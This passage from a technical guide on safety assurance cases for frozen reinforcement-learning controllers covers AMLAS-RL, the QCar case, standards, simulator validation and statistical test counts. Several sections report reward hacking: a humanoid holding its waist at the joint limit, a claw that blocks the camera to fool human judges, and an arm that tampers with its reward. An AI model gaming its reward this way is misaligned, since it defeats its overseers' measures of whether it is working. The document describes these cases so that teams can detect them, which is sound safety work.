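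| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Training encourages exploration and returns to states where appropriate |
| Completeness | The examples cover the operating conditions | The simulator covers the operating environment |

For the forest drone, relevance would include realistic sensor noise, and accuracy would include how far a gust pushes the aircraft. Completeness would require clusters of trees as well as single ones. Balance would require enough training near trees, where mistakes have serious consequences, even though most of a flight may be through open air.

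The order of the stages causes a problem for claims about balance. In supervised learning, a team can check the balance of a data set before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the states in the training data depend partly on what the policy does, which the reward function influences. If the reward strongly favours short routes, the drone may soon stop visiting the edges of the forest and gather little experience there. The reward function belongs to stage four, so a team cannot settle the stage-three claims about balance until stage four is under way. Imrie and colleagues recognise this overlap and leave it to future work. In the meantime, a team can treat the stage-three claims as provisional and check them against the states the drone visited during training.

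The other stages change less. In stage two, the team identifies requirements that conflict with the main goal, such as a limit on time in unsafe zones when the shortest route crosses one, so that developers know about the trade-offs before they design the reward. In stage four, the development log must include the reward function and any separate cost function. If the policy learns to score well through unwanted behaviour (reward hacking), a vague safety requirement may be the cause, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

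Verification must also use measures separate from the reward, such as distance from obstacles, to check whether the policy behaves safely, because a high score can show only that it has learned what the reward function measures. In stage six, the error log records sequences of states, since a single frame may not reveal what led to a crash. The delivery vehicle failed some of its targeted tests at stage five, so it did not reach stage six.

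### What the QCar case lost by coming afterwards

AMLAS-RL assumes that the safety argument develops alongside the controller. In Sivakumar's thesis, the argument came after other researchers had trained the controller and published their results. The controller had to drive a Quanser QCar, a scaled model car for teaching and research, across an indoor four-way junction without traffic lights and with at most four cars present. The other cars always went straight on, driving either cautiously or aggressively at one of five speeds between 0.3 and 1.5 metres per second.

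Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. This analysis led to two goals, preventing collisions with other vehicles and preventing unintended acceleration. She then applied stages one, two and six of AMLAS, leaving out the data, learning and verification stages. The performance requirements included avoiding collisions with a success rate of at least 96 per cent and beating an existing controller by at least 2 per cent.

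The case contains no argument for the 96 per cent figure, which would allow a collision in one crossing out of 25. Since the controller's results were already public, a reader cannot tell whether the figure was based on the hazard or on those results. A robustness requirement, that the car "shall perform as expected" in every situation within its operating environment, specifies no measurement, so no test could show that the car had failed it.

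The evidence is weaker than the diagrams suggest. Sivakumar used published results from four scenarios in which the cars crossed without colliding to show that the requirements were valid. Those results are about the controller, and would be the same if the requirements had left out an important hazard. She also used them as evidence that the trained policy worked once integrated into the car. The thesis describes them as simulation results, but they come from the original paper's section on hardware, so it is unclear how much they establish about the physical vehicle.

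A case written afterwards still has some use. Sivakumar wanted to give researchers a complete public example, because companies rarely release theirs, and she showed that the AMLAS structure could describe a finished controller. A reviewer can also use such a case to find missing evidence. But it is too late to withhold the verification plan from the developers, and a training record they never kept may be impossible to reconstruct. Changing the design is also expensive by then. The team should set its limits from the hazards alone and commission new tests from people who did not build the controller.

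### Five claims for a frozen policy

AMLAS provides most of what is needed for a simpler argument about a frozen reinforcement learning policy. The top claim is that the controller is acceptably safe in its stated operating conditions. The argument supports this with a claim about each stage from requirements to operation.

| Claim | Evidence that answers it | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
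| 1. The safety requirements are right | Hazard analysis, expert review and simulations of a system that obeys the requirements | An accident occurs although the controller met every requirement |
| 2. The simulator is valid for this use | Comparisons of simulated and real responses to the same actions | The real vehicle needs much more room to stop than the simulated one |
| 3. The policy meets the requirements | Independent tests with confidence bounds, searches for failures, and proofs | The failure rate is above its limit, or one episode breaks an absolute ban |
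| 4. The deployed software is the tested policy | Version records, file checks and repeat tests on the final hardware | The installed controller behaves differently from the tested one |
| 5. Protection works when the policy fails | Tests with deliberately bad actions and faults, and a separate analysis of the backup controller | One fault disables both the policy and its protection |

The idea for the last column comes from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021), which provides templates for "argument defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim or its support. If the team writes down possible defeaters before testing, it has something specific to look for and will find it harder to explain away a bad result later.

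Claim 1 can fail even when the policy behaves perfectly. For the forest drone, engineers could simulate an idealised aircraft that always tries to stay exactly 0.25 metres from trees. If gusts still blow it into branches, the limit is too small, and no amount of testing the real policy against that limit would reveal the mistake.

The argument includes a separate claim about the simulator because the policy is both trained and tested in it. AMLAS includes a similar claim within verification, that the test platform represents the operational one. In reinforcement learning, an error in the simulator can affect training and testing in the same way. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the policy may learn to brake late and still pass every test. Running more tests in the same simulator would increase the team's confidence in the policy without exposing the error.

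Claim 3 is what most people mean when they ask whether a controller is safe. It covers all the safety requirements, including limits on probability and absolute bans, and each requirement needs evidence suited to its form. If the proof uses a simplified model of the policy and its environment, the team must also show that the model represents them well enough. AMLAS makes this a separate claim in its verification pattern.

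The fourth claim matters because technical changes often happen between testing and release. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a model trained with the TensorFlow software library and installed with TensorFlow Lite, a smaller version that stores the weights at lower precision. In a controller, the lower precision may slightly alter an action, which alters the next state and therefore the next action. Comparing outputs for a list of separate inputs could miss the accumulated effect, so testers should also run whole episodes on the final hardware. These runs need the same sensor processing and time delays as the released system, since even a perfect copy of the weights can behave differently if its readings arrive late.

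Changes to a frozen controller are easier to control than changes to some other AI products. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that applications built on another company's language model may change in ways their owners can't control. A team that holds its controller's policy file can avoid this, provided it also controls the surrounding libraries and sensor software.

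Claim 5 needs the most care with arithmetic. Suppose that an accident happens only when the policy fails and its protection fails as well. Then

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{policy fails}) \times P(\text{protection fails} \mid \text{policy fails})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the policy and its protection each fail on one mission in 100, and the failures are independent, an accident happens on one mission in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the policy's failures come from a dirty sensor that also blinds the runtime monitor. Protection then fails in at least half of the cases where it is needed, and the accident rate is about one in 200. Testing the monitor on ordinary missions would not reveal this, so the team has to test it in the situations that make the policy fail.

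These claims depend on each other. A simulated test result under claim 3 applies to the real machine only if claims 2 and 4 are true. A monitor that enforces a badly chosen limit gives no protection against that mistake, so claim 5 can't make up for a failure of claim 1. The QCar case has a hazard analysis for claim 1 and four scenarios for claim 3, but nothing that validates the simulator or shows what would happen if the policy failed.

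The decomposition covers the controller, but the assurance case for a complete vehicle must cover more. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) includes manufacturing, maintenance and decommissioning as well as development. A controller may pass all its tests and still be dangerous if a garage fits a replacement sensor at the wrong angle. Assumptions such as correct sensor alignment belong in the diagram, with a named person responsible for checking each one in service.

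### What standards ask for

Bragg and Habli quote earlier work that distinguishes goal-based from prescriptive certification. In goal-based certification, the developer writes out the argument for safety as a case. In prescriptive certification, the standard lists what the developer must do and leaves implicit why that should be enough. The choice matters for reinforcement learning because a list designed for hand-written code may include steps that no longer provide the assurance they were meant to, as happened with structural coverage in DO-178C.

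For road vehicles, ISO 26262 explicitly requires a safety case argument, and in 2019 a MISRA working group published guidelines for writing one. The group has since turned to vehicles with high or full driving automation, defining safety as the prevention of harm to people. ISO 26262 was not written with learned controllers in mind, and Imrie and colleagues say that functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the distinctive features of machine-learning software. Several other documents are meant to fill this gap. ISO 21448 covers the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, and Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with it, or with similar guidance, to cover the wider system. AMLAS has also supported the work on ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

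Aviation software follows the prescriptive approach. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, development and verification, and applicants show that they have met them. They can write an assurance case to explain how a learned policy satisfies an objective, or why they propose another method, but the standard does not require one. Sivakumar overstates the requirement by listing DO-178C among the standards that mandate a safety case. The FAA's roadmap does not provide a set of tests for a reinforcement learning policy.

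Paterson and colleagues list medical devices among the industries where standards or regulations require safety cases. The National Health Service in England has published supplementary guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare. The developer of an insulin controller could use it for the overall structure of the safety case, but would need AMLAS-RL or something similar for the simulator, the reward function and the effects of one dose on the next.

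Developers in any industry should check the scope of a standard's current edition before relying on it, because a document with "machine learning" in its title may still be written as if every developer had a labelled data set. They should check whether the scope includes reinforcement learning, whether the standard permits learning after release, and whether the regulator expects a full assurance case or a completed list of objectives. In aviation, the documents to check are the guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and ARP6983/ED-324, a joint document from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. For road vehicles, they include ISO/PAS 8800, the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products and the UN regulation on automated driving.

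### Guidance that mentions reinforcement learning

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B, 2022), sets objectives for the learned component, the system around it and the complete platform. One objective in an earlier edition unintentionally excluded reinforcement learning by referring to "training, test and verification data", which implied supervised learning. The 2022 edition replaced that objective with a requirement to tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with training inputs.

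Several objectives have a specific interpretation for reinforcement learning. The first is that developers acquire and control data appropriately, which here concerns the connection between the policy and the environment that generates its experience. Developers need to show that training adequately explored the combinations of states and actions. If rewards are random, they may have to repeat the same combination many times, because one lucky result could make a bad action look good. They should also control changes to the training environment as they would changes to a data set, because an unrecorded adjustment to the simulator's friction, for example, would change what the policy learned.

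Another objective is that processing the data before training does not introduce errors. A developer who simplifies a continuous distance reading into "near", "middle" and "far", for example, would have to check that the software puts each reading in the correct group. If a neural network extracts information from images as part of the policy, SCSC treats it as part of the learned algorithm, so it needs the same evidence as the rest of the policy even if the developer calls it preprocessing.

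The most useful distinction is between two kinds of reward fault. In the first, the environment returns the wrong reward. For example, a simulated drone might clip a branch and receive no penalty because the simulator didn't register a collision. In the second, the environment calculates the reward correctly, but the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. A drone that earns points only for speed may learn to fly too close to trees. SCSC puts these faults under different objectives, and they need different checks. Testing the simulator's collision detector can reveal the missing penalty, but not the mistake of rewarding only speed.

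The guidance does not prescribe a structure for the assurance case. Developers should provide evidence that they have met the objectives, but they may argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment in their application. This flexibility makes the guidance easy to combine with the five claims. For example, control of the training environment supports claim 2, and tolerance of unfamiliar inputs supports claims 3 and 5. The 2022 edition also compares the guidance with AMLAS and UL 4600, so a team using either can see where its existing evidence fits.

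Several projects had applied SCSC's objectives by 2022, but the working group said that the justification for them was still much stronger in theory than in practice, and that they were not yet "proven through use". SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) continues the guidance and still deliberately includes little on legal and regulatory requirements. A developer who meets every objective may still have to persuade the regulator that the evidence is good enough.

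## What the training record and the simulator must show

Of the five claims for a frozen policy, claim 2 (the simulator is valid) and claim 4 (the installed software is the tested policy) depend on work that begins before there is a policy to test. Evidence for both starts with the training record, the team's account of how it produced the policy.

### What to keep from training

| Item | What the team keeps | What it supports |
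|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The code of every version, with the reason for each change | Claim 3, by explaining failures and suggesting behaviour to test |
| Algorithm and settings | Library versions, network size, length of training, any earlier network it started from | Future retraining |
| Random seeds | Every seed, including those of failed runs | Future retraining |
| Simulated conditions | The range of each condition and when it applied | Claim 2, and the operating conditions in the top claim |
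| Selection rule | The rule for choosing the final weights, written before the results | Claim 3, by showing how the team arrived at the tested policy |
| Discarded candidates | Their weights, their scores and the reasons for rejecting them | Claim 3, because the best of many scores is partly luck |
| Final weights | The file and its checksum, a number that changes if the file does | Claim 4 |

These items let a reviewer check the other evidence and help the team find the cause when a test fails. They do not show that the controller is safe, because a team can keep perfect records of a dangerous policy.

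The record should hold the reward function as code because a written formula can be wrong. For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues describe a reward that adds points for getting closer to the destination and deducts them for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. Their published formula subtracts the penalties but lists them as negative numbers, −0.1 and −10, so a developer who copied it would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The trained vehicle hit the obstacle in only 7.56 per cent of the internal tests, so the team's code probably has the right sign.

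The training record should also give the reasons for each change. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to point InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, by changing the speeds of three wheels inside it. After launch, new safety limits capped the satellite's rotation at 20 degrees per second on each axis. The team added a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second and trained the existing network for another billion steps. It also penalised abrupt changes in the wheel commands, to stop the network from exploiting the new reward by switching the wheels between extremes. A later developer who didn't know the reason for this second penalty might delete it as cosmetic.

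Simulated conditions can change during training without anyone noticing. Many teams use a curriculum, which makes the task harder as the policy improves. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot in four stages. By the end of one stage, the curriculum had reached a walking speed of 1.7 metres per second. The saved file contained only the network, not the curriculum's speed, so the next stage started again at 1.0 metres per second and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. A training record that gave only the highest speed would overstate how much the policy had recently practised at that speed.

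### What the reward curve can hide

Reward hacking is hard to find in a training record because the reward curve looks good. In one example, the policy for Bora's humanoid controlled ten leg joints and the waist. For training on rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist because the penalty came from the settings for a robot with different hips. The policy then twisted the waist to its 45-degree limit and held it there on every step.

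If twisting the waist further always helps slightly, perhaps with balance, and nothing in the reward penalises it, the policy will twist until it reaches the joint's limit. A real robot that walked like this would probably strain the joint. Yet the faulty policy earned a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8 per cent against 5.3). The two rewards aren't strictly comparable because the correction changed the reward function. Bora also used only one training seed and no physical robot. Still, the recorded waist angle shows the fault directly.

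The fall rate is a safety measurement separate from the reward, yet the faulty policy did better on it. The team therefore needs a separate measurement for every safety requirement, and should also log how close each joint, motor and sensor comes to its limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, lists a reward that rises while task measurements do not improve as a sign of reward hacking. If a policy does something that looks physically impossible, the tutorial suggests trying to reproduce the behaviour with a scripted policy to check for a simulator bug.

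An assurance case should measure the policy's performance separately from the signal that trains it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2017 in which people watched single-camera clips of a robot claw and judged which showed a better attempt to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Recording the contact force between the claw and the object would also have shown that the claw was not holding it.

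Averages can hide a failure even when the team logs the right quantity. One of Bora's curricula made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error fell below 0.25 radians. The average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the exercise became harder at every check. But the robot had learned to keep both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have lifted the leg was missing its target by about 1.03 radians (59 degrees). An error of that size in one of ten joints for 30 per cent of the motion adds only 0.03 radians to the average. Recording the largest error would have revealed the failure.

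Training logs can also misrepresent the policy that will be deployed. Developers add random noise to the actions during training so that the policy tries new ones, and they normally switch it off for deployment. In Bora's logs, the robot's foot reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target height. Without the noise, the robot did not lift the foot at all, because the noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe. Safety measurements for the assurance case should come from the policy as deployed.

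The test program needs checking too. When Bora pushed the simulated robots from one side, 88 per cent fell after a push of 0.5 metres per second but only 50 per cent after a push of 2.0. The program had started all the robots together, so every push came at the same point in the stride, and testing more robots would not have corrected the result. When the pushes came at random times and from four directions, 3 per cent of walking robots fell after the weaker push and 47 per cent after the stronger one.

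A policy may also discover a loophole late in training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a staged task in which a simulated robot arm could tamper with its reward by holding its position in a certain region. The policy was unlikely to find this by random movement, but did so consistently once the target happened to fall inside the region. Finding no problem halfway through training therefore does not remove the need to check the final weights.

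### Random seeds and retraining

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In reinforcement learning it affects the network's initial weights, the starting states of episodes and the exploratory actions. Two training runs with identical code but different seeds produce different policies, and sometimes one works while the other does not. Bora cites studies from 2021 and 2024 that found that conclusions about deep reinforcement learning are sensitive to the choice of seeds.

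A different kind of variation is easily mistaken for this one. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained three policies for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station, and tested each in 10,000 simulated environments with ten seeds.

| Policy | Success rate at normal mass |
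|---|---|
| No curriculum | 9.77 ± 0.43% |
| Curriculum, later flown on the station | 91.99 ± 0.17% |
| Curriculum with a wider range of masses | 95.4 ± 0.38% |

The ten seeds set the test positions, so the small margins show how consistently each finished policy performs on new goals, but not what a second training run would produce. Stewart and colleagues attribute the third policy's advantage to the wider range of masses, but the difference is only 3.4 percentage points and they describe just one policy of each type, so another training run of each might reverse the order. The gap between the first two policies is so large that the curriculum probably explains it.

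Variation between training seeds has little direct bearing on a single frozen policy. Suppose that five runs succeed on 92, 91, 90, 89 and 40 per cent of missions, and the team deploys the first. The fifth run does not make the deployed policy less safe, and the team can test that policy directly. But if a new sensor forces the team to retrain a year later, the poor run matters a great deal. A claim that the training process reliably produces acceptable policies needs evidence from several complete runs with different seeds, including the failures.

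### Comparing the simulator with the machine

A simulator is valid for an assurance case if it predicts the real machine's behavior closely enough to judge whether the machine meets its safety requirements. Engineers usually compare individual parts of the simulation with the real machine first, and then compare whole runs.

A motor test can measure the step response, which is how the motor's output changes after a sudden change in the command. *E2E-Fly* (2026) recorded throttle changes on a motor test stand to build its drone simulator. Such a test gives the time constant, the time the motor takes to complete about 63 per cent of the change. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a value of about 0.15 seconds for very small drones, although simulators often assume an immediate response. If a controller sends 50 commands per second, such a motor completes only about 12 per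 cent of a requested change before the next command arrives.

The effect of rotor delay depends on how fast the machine moves. *AM-Bench* (2026) identified the rotor response of a real six-rotor drone from its flight logs, then simulated the drone following a moving height target. When the target changed rapidly, adding the rotor delay raised the tracking error by 19 per cent, to 2.33 cm. When it changed slowly, the error with the delay was 0.58 cm. Engineers who compared only slow movements might conclude that their simulator was accurate enough.

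Delays also occur in the sensors and the software that estimates the machine's position. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) uses data from the real platform to estimate the delays in its actuators, sensors and state estimator. *AgilePE* (2026) models a thrust delay of 45 milliseconds that varies by up to 30 per cent, because policies trained in idealised simulators often send rapid commands that destabilise real aircraft.

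To model sensor noise, Djebko and colleagues put a test model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, cooled it and recorded its gyroscopes and magnetometers as it warmed up. They kept the data from the temperatures expected in orbit and separated slow drift from rapid noise. The simulator then drew one drift value for each episode and a new noise value at each step. If it had drawn both values at each step, the errors would mostly have cancelled out, and the policy would not have been trained with a gyroscope that reads slightly high for a whole manoeuvre.

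Disturbances need their own checks. The InnoCube satellite was more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's magnetic field was twisting it. The team estimated the effect from flight data, then switched on the satellite's magnetic coils one at a time. The changes matched what the coils should produce, which gave the team a reason to trust the estimate.

Whole-run comparisons show how these parts work together. *Crazyflow* (2026) compares the positions of a small drone in paired real and simulated flights. Its simulator's error was at least 46 per cent smaller than those of widely used alternatives. The comparison uses the second of three laps to reduce the influence of starting and stopping. That is fair when comparing simulators, but an assurance case must also cover takeoff and landing. The error is also averaged over the lap, whereas a team with a separation limit of 0.25 metres would need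 to know the largest error near an obstacle.

### States that only the new policy visits

Close agreement between the simulator and the logs applies only to the kinds of states and actions that the engineers compared. The logs often come from an existing controller, and a learned policy may behave quite differently. Djebko and colleagues found that their network tended to send more aggressive commands than the satellite's conventional controller. Even if the simulator matched the conventional controller's logs perfectly, those logs might contain few of the commands that the network uses most.

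Some simulators have a similar limitation built in. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) ran a neural controller on a model of the X-62A, a modified F-16. The model joins simpler models, each fitted to flight-test data from one flight condition. Its accuracy is best established near those conditions, but nothing prevents a learned controller from leaving them.

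Flight tests of an interceptor aircraft in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) show how easily a policy can enter states that were absent from its training. Training episodes stopped when the aircraft reached its target. In six test flights, the target was a fixed virtual point, so the aircraft flew through it and the policy kept running. In three of those flights, the aircraft then made an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view.

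Developers should validate the simulator on the trajectories the new policy produces. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers flew a learned policy on a real drone in an indoor arena and, at each step, compared the next state predicted by the simulator with the one they recorded. This comparison shows where the simulator is wrong, but small errors at each step may still add up to a large one.

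Let $e_t$ be the distance between the simulated and real states at step $t$, and suppose the simulator adds an error of at most $\delta$ at each step. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the control loop, including the policy's corrections, can multiply an existing difference in one step. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \delta$$

If both start in the same state, applying this repeatedly gives

$$e_T \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1})$$

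Assume the step error is 1 mm and an episode lasts 250 steps. If $L = 0.95$, the policy corrects differences faster than they build up, and the total stays below 20 mm. If $L = 1$, the total can reach 250 mm, which is the drone's separation limit. If $L = 1.02$, the bound is about 7 metres. These are worst cases, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but small step errors can still add up, so a team should compare whole episodes as well as single steps.

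If the team corrects the simulator and retrains, it has to repeat the comparison with the new policy.

### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches the machine exactly, so developers often train the policy on many slightly different versions of it, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws properties such as mass, delay or sensor noise from chosen ranges. The policy isn't given these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the ranges.

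For InnoCube, the team varied the satellite's simulated moment of inertia by 15 per cent on each axis, although its best estimate differed from the design value by at most 2.5 per cent. It increased the measured sensor noise by 20 per cent and allowed a 25 per cent error in the correction for the satellite's magnetism. The team had planned to use two sets of magnetic coils for this correction but dropped the second for safety reasons. It judged that the remaining error was within the simulated range.

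Randomisation does not cover effects that are missing from the simulator. InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after switching on, and the simulator did not model this delay. The policy handled the delay in flight, but the simulator could not have shown that it would. The team must also measure the machine to show that the real values lie within the randomised ranges.

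Training a policy over a range of conditions does not prove that it performs well throughout that range. The Astrobee policy that later flew succeeded in 92.0 per cent of simulated tests at normal mass and 89.2 per cent over the widest range of masses. Those averages do not show whether the failures were concentrated among the lightest robots. The team should test the frozen policy separately at the edges of each range and under difficult combinations, such as a heavy load with a slow motor.

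Wider ranges are not always better. That widest range changed the mass of a 9.0877 kg robot by up to 9.0877 kg in either direction, so it included robots that weighed almost nothing. The tilt-rotor developers warn that too much randomisation reduces task performance, and *E2E-Fly* calls finding the right balance an open challenge.

### From simulation to real operation

A series of tests, each with more real equipment than the last, lets a team find differences while a failure is still cheap.

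| Test | What is real | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Nothing | The policy fails under the conditions it trained in |
| Second simulator with the product's software | Control software | Wrong units or signals, reliance on a quirk of the first simulator |
| Hardware in the loop | The target computer, sometimes with sensors or motors, connected to a simulator | Late commands, rounding errors, communication faults |
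| Restricted physical test | The machine, in a controlled space | Wrong models of motors, friction or sensors |
| Restricted operation | The machine in its intended setting, under tight limits | Conditions that nobody anticipated |

Before each test, the team should decide which results allow it to continue and which send it back. A restricted test can also separate two possible causes of failure. When the interceptor missed a real moving target, its developers could not tell whether the policy or the vision system was at fault. They replaced the target with a virtual one whose position the policy received directly. The aircraft could intercept the virtual target, which suggested that the vision system was at fault.

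Stewart and colleagues followed most of this sequence with Astrobee. After the training simulator, they tested the policy in NASA's simulator, which runs the same control code as the robot. They then floated a physical Astrobee, with and without a robotic arm attached, on air bearings over a granite table, where it could move in two directions and rotate about one axis. Finally, the policy controlled the robot on the space station, where it undocked, moved, rotated and docked again.

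When undocking on the station, the robot stopped short of its 0.5-metre target but within the permitted error of 0.1 metres. The paper gives no success rate for the flights to compare with the 92 per cent from simulation. Only one of the three policies ran on hardware. Stewart and colleagues believe that their other simulated results would also have been reproduced on the station, but one policy's success does not establish that.

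The InnoCube trial measured the gap better. Its first test ran while operators were in radio contact, during a pass of at most 12 minutes. Later tests ran unattended for up to 15 minutes, with limits on wheel speed and acceleration and a monitor that could switch the controller off. On 17 December 2025, the satellite performed seven manoeuvres, which the team then repeated in the simulator. The table shows how long the satellite took to settle within one degree of its target on every axis.

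| Manoeuvre | Simulated (seconds) | In orbit (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 44 |
| 2 | 38 | 92 |
| 3 | 38 | 66 |
| 4 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 | 38 | 96 |
| 6 | 38 | 74 |
| 7 | 36 | 44 |

The satellite reached the required accuracy every time, but took 66 seconds on average instead of the simulated 34. The simulator's validity therefore depends on the requirement. It correctly predicted that the satellite would settle within one degree. If the requirement were to settle within 60 seconds, the simulator would predict seven passes, but four of the manoeuvres would fail in orbit.

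Unreliable wheels at low speed probably explain part of the delay. During an earlier manoeuvre, one wheel twice did not respond to commands for several seconds, and settling took 132 seconds. Djebko and colleagues left this behaviour out of the simulator because they wanted to show that the policy could handle surprises. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in an assurance case, a known difference this large between the simulator and the real system would count against claim 2 until the team had modelled it and repeated the tests.

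The team also had no independent check on the accuracy figures, because it calculated the satellite's direction from the same gyroscopes that the policy used. If a gyroscope drifted, the policy could point the satellite in the wrong direction while the data showed it on target.

After a physical test, developers may also want to keep training the controller on the machine. *Control of a Twin Rotor using Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a learned controller on a laboratory rig showed a steady offset that was absent in simulation, and suggests further training on the real system. This might remove the offset, but it would also produce a new policy that the team would have to test.

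### The policy on the target computer

Differences other than lower-precision weights can also undermine claim 4. Developers may remove some weights to fit the network on a smaller computer, and that computer may round the network's calculations differently or take longer to complete them.

The simplest way to limit these changes is to start with a small network. Astrobee's policy had to fit in less than 1 MB, so Stewart and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 neurons. InnoCube's network took up about 105 kB without compression, but the team still had to write a new program to run it on the satellite's microcontroller. A mistake in such a program could change the policy's actions even if every weight were correct.

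To check for this, testers can feed the same recorded states to both versions and find the largest difference between their actions. Bora made a similar comparison after adding inputs to the humanoid's network, and the enlarged network reproduced the original actions to within 0.00001. The states should include rare and dangerous ones, since the two versions may agree everywhere except near an obstacle.

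The acceptable difference depends on the control loop. Rounding adds to $\delta$ in the earlier formula, so a loop that corrects differences can tolerate more rounding than one that magnifies them. Policies that choose from a short list of actions need particular care because a tiny rounding error can reverse the decision when two scores are close, such as 0.5001 for "left" and 0.5000 for "right".

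Timing needs a separate test. InnoCube's computer took about 38 milliseconds to calculate each action, which is easily fast enough for a controller that acts once per second but too slow for one that acts 50 times per second. Testers should measure the longest calculation time with all the other software running, because a single late command may matter more than the average. The inputs must also arrive on time. The interceptor's developers trained their policy at 40 to 50 updates per second, but the data link in early flights provided only 10 to 20.

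Software around the network can also change its behaviour. InnoCube's original network trained with wheel accelerations of up to 336 rpm per second, but on its first flight the satellite's software capped them at 50. The satellite could not respond as it had in training, even though the network's weights were the same. The whole-episode tests on the final hardware should therefore run with every such limit active.

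## Statistical testing: how many trials and under which conditions

The claim that a policy meets its safety requirements (claim 3) usually depends on test episodes. For example, the forest drone is allowed to break its separation limit on at most 1 in 1,000 flights of up to ten minutes. Once the team has frozen the policy and validated the simulator, it has to decide how many flights would show that the policy meets this requirement, and under which conditions to run them.

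### Tests without a failure

Let $p$ be the probability that the drone breaks the limit on one flight, and suppose that the flights are independent. The probability that $n$ flights are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. A drone that fails exactly 1 flight in 1,000 would complete 100 clean flights about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 clean flights are very weak evidence that a drone is better than that. The team needs so many flights that a drone at the limit would seldom complete them all. If "seldom" means at most 5 per cent of the time, then

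$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{which gives}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Claim: the failure rate is below | Failure-free episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For small failure rates, $3/p$ is close enough. The 95 per cent means that a drone with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that this drone has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the team knew before the test.

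The drone's 2,995 flights add up to about 500 hours, which is easy to run in a simulator but would take a real drone three weeks of continuous flying. For airliners, engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

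A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A drone that fails once in 2,000 flights is twice as good as the limit requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. A team that expects its policy to be only slightly better than the limit should therefore plan a longer test that allows some failures.

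### When some episodes fail

If $k$ of $n$ episodes fail, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With no failures, this reduces to the rule above. The RL-STPA drone study flew 20 episodes at each wind speed. With no failures in 20 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent, and with one failure it could be as high as 21.6 per cent. Showing that the failure rate is within the limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 flights if none fails and about 4,740 if one does.

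GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this bound to test policies that a buyer can run but not inspect, because the vendor supplies only a program that returns an action for each observation. They calculated how many episodes it takes to show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
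| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the policy's failure rate approaches the limit. One policy, which drove a simulated car, failed 4.6 per cent of 10,000 episodes. This was below the 5 per cent limit, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent, so the policy did not pass.

GS and colleagues also suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but a team that moves to the next row of the table after each failed test will have less confidence in the result than the table states. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 5 per cent of episodes. It has a 10 per cent chance of passing after 45 episodes. If the team extends the test to 77 episodes when the policy doesn't pass, and to 105 when it still doesn't, its chance of passing at some point rises to about 18 per cent. The team should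 either fix the number of episodes beforehand or use a sequential test, whose limits allow for repeated looks at the results.

### The conditions behind a bound

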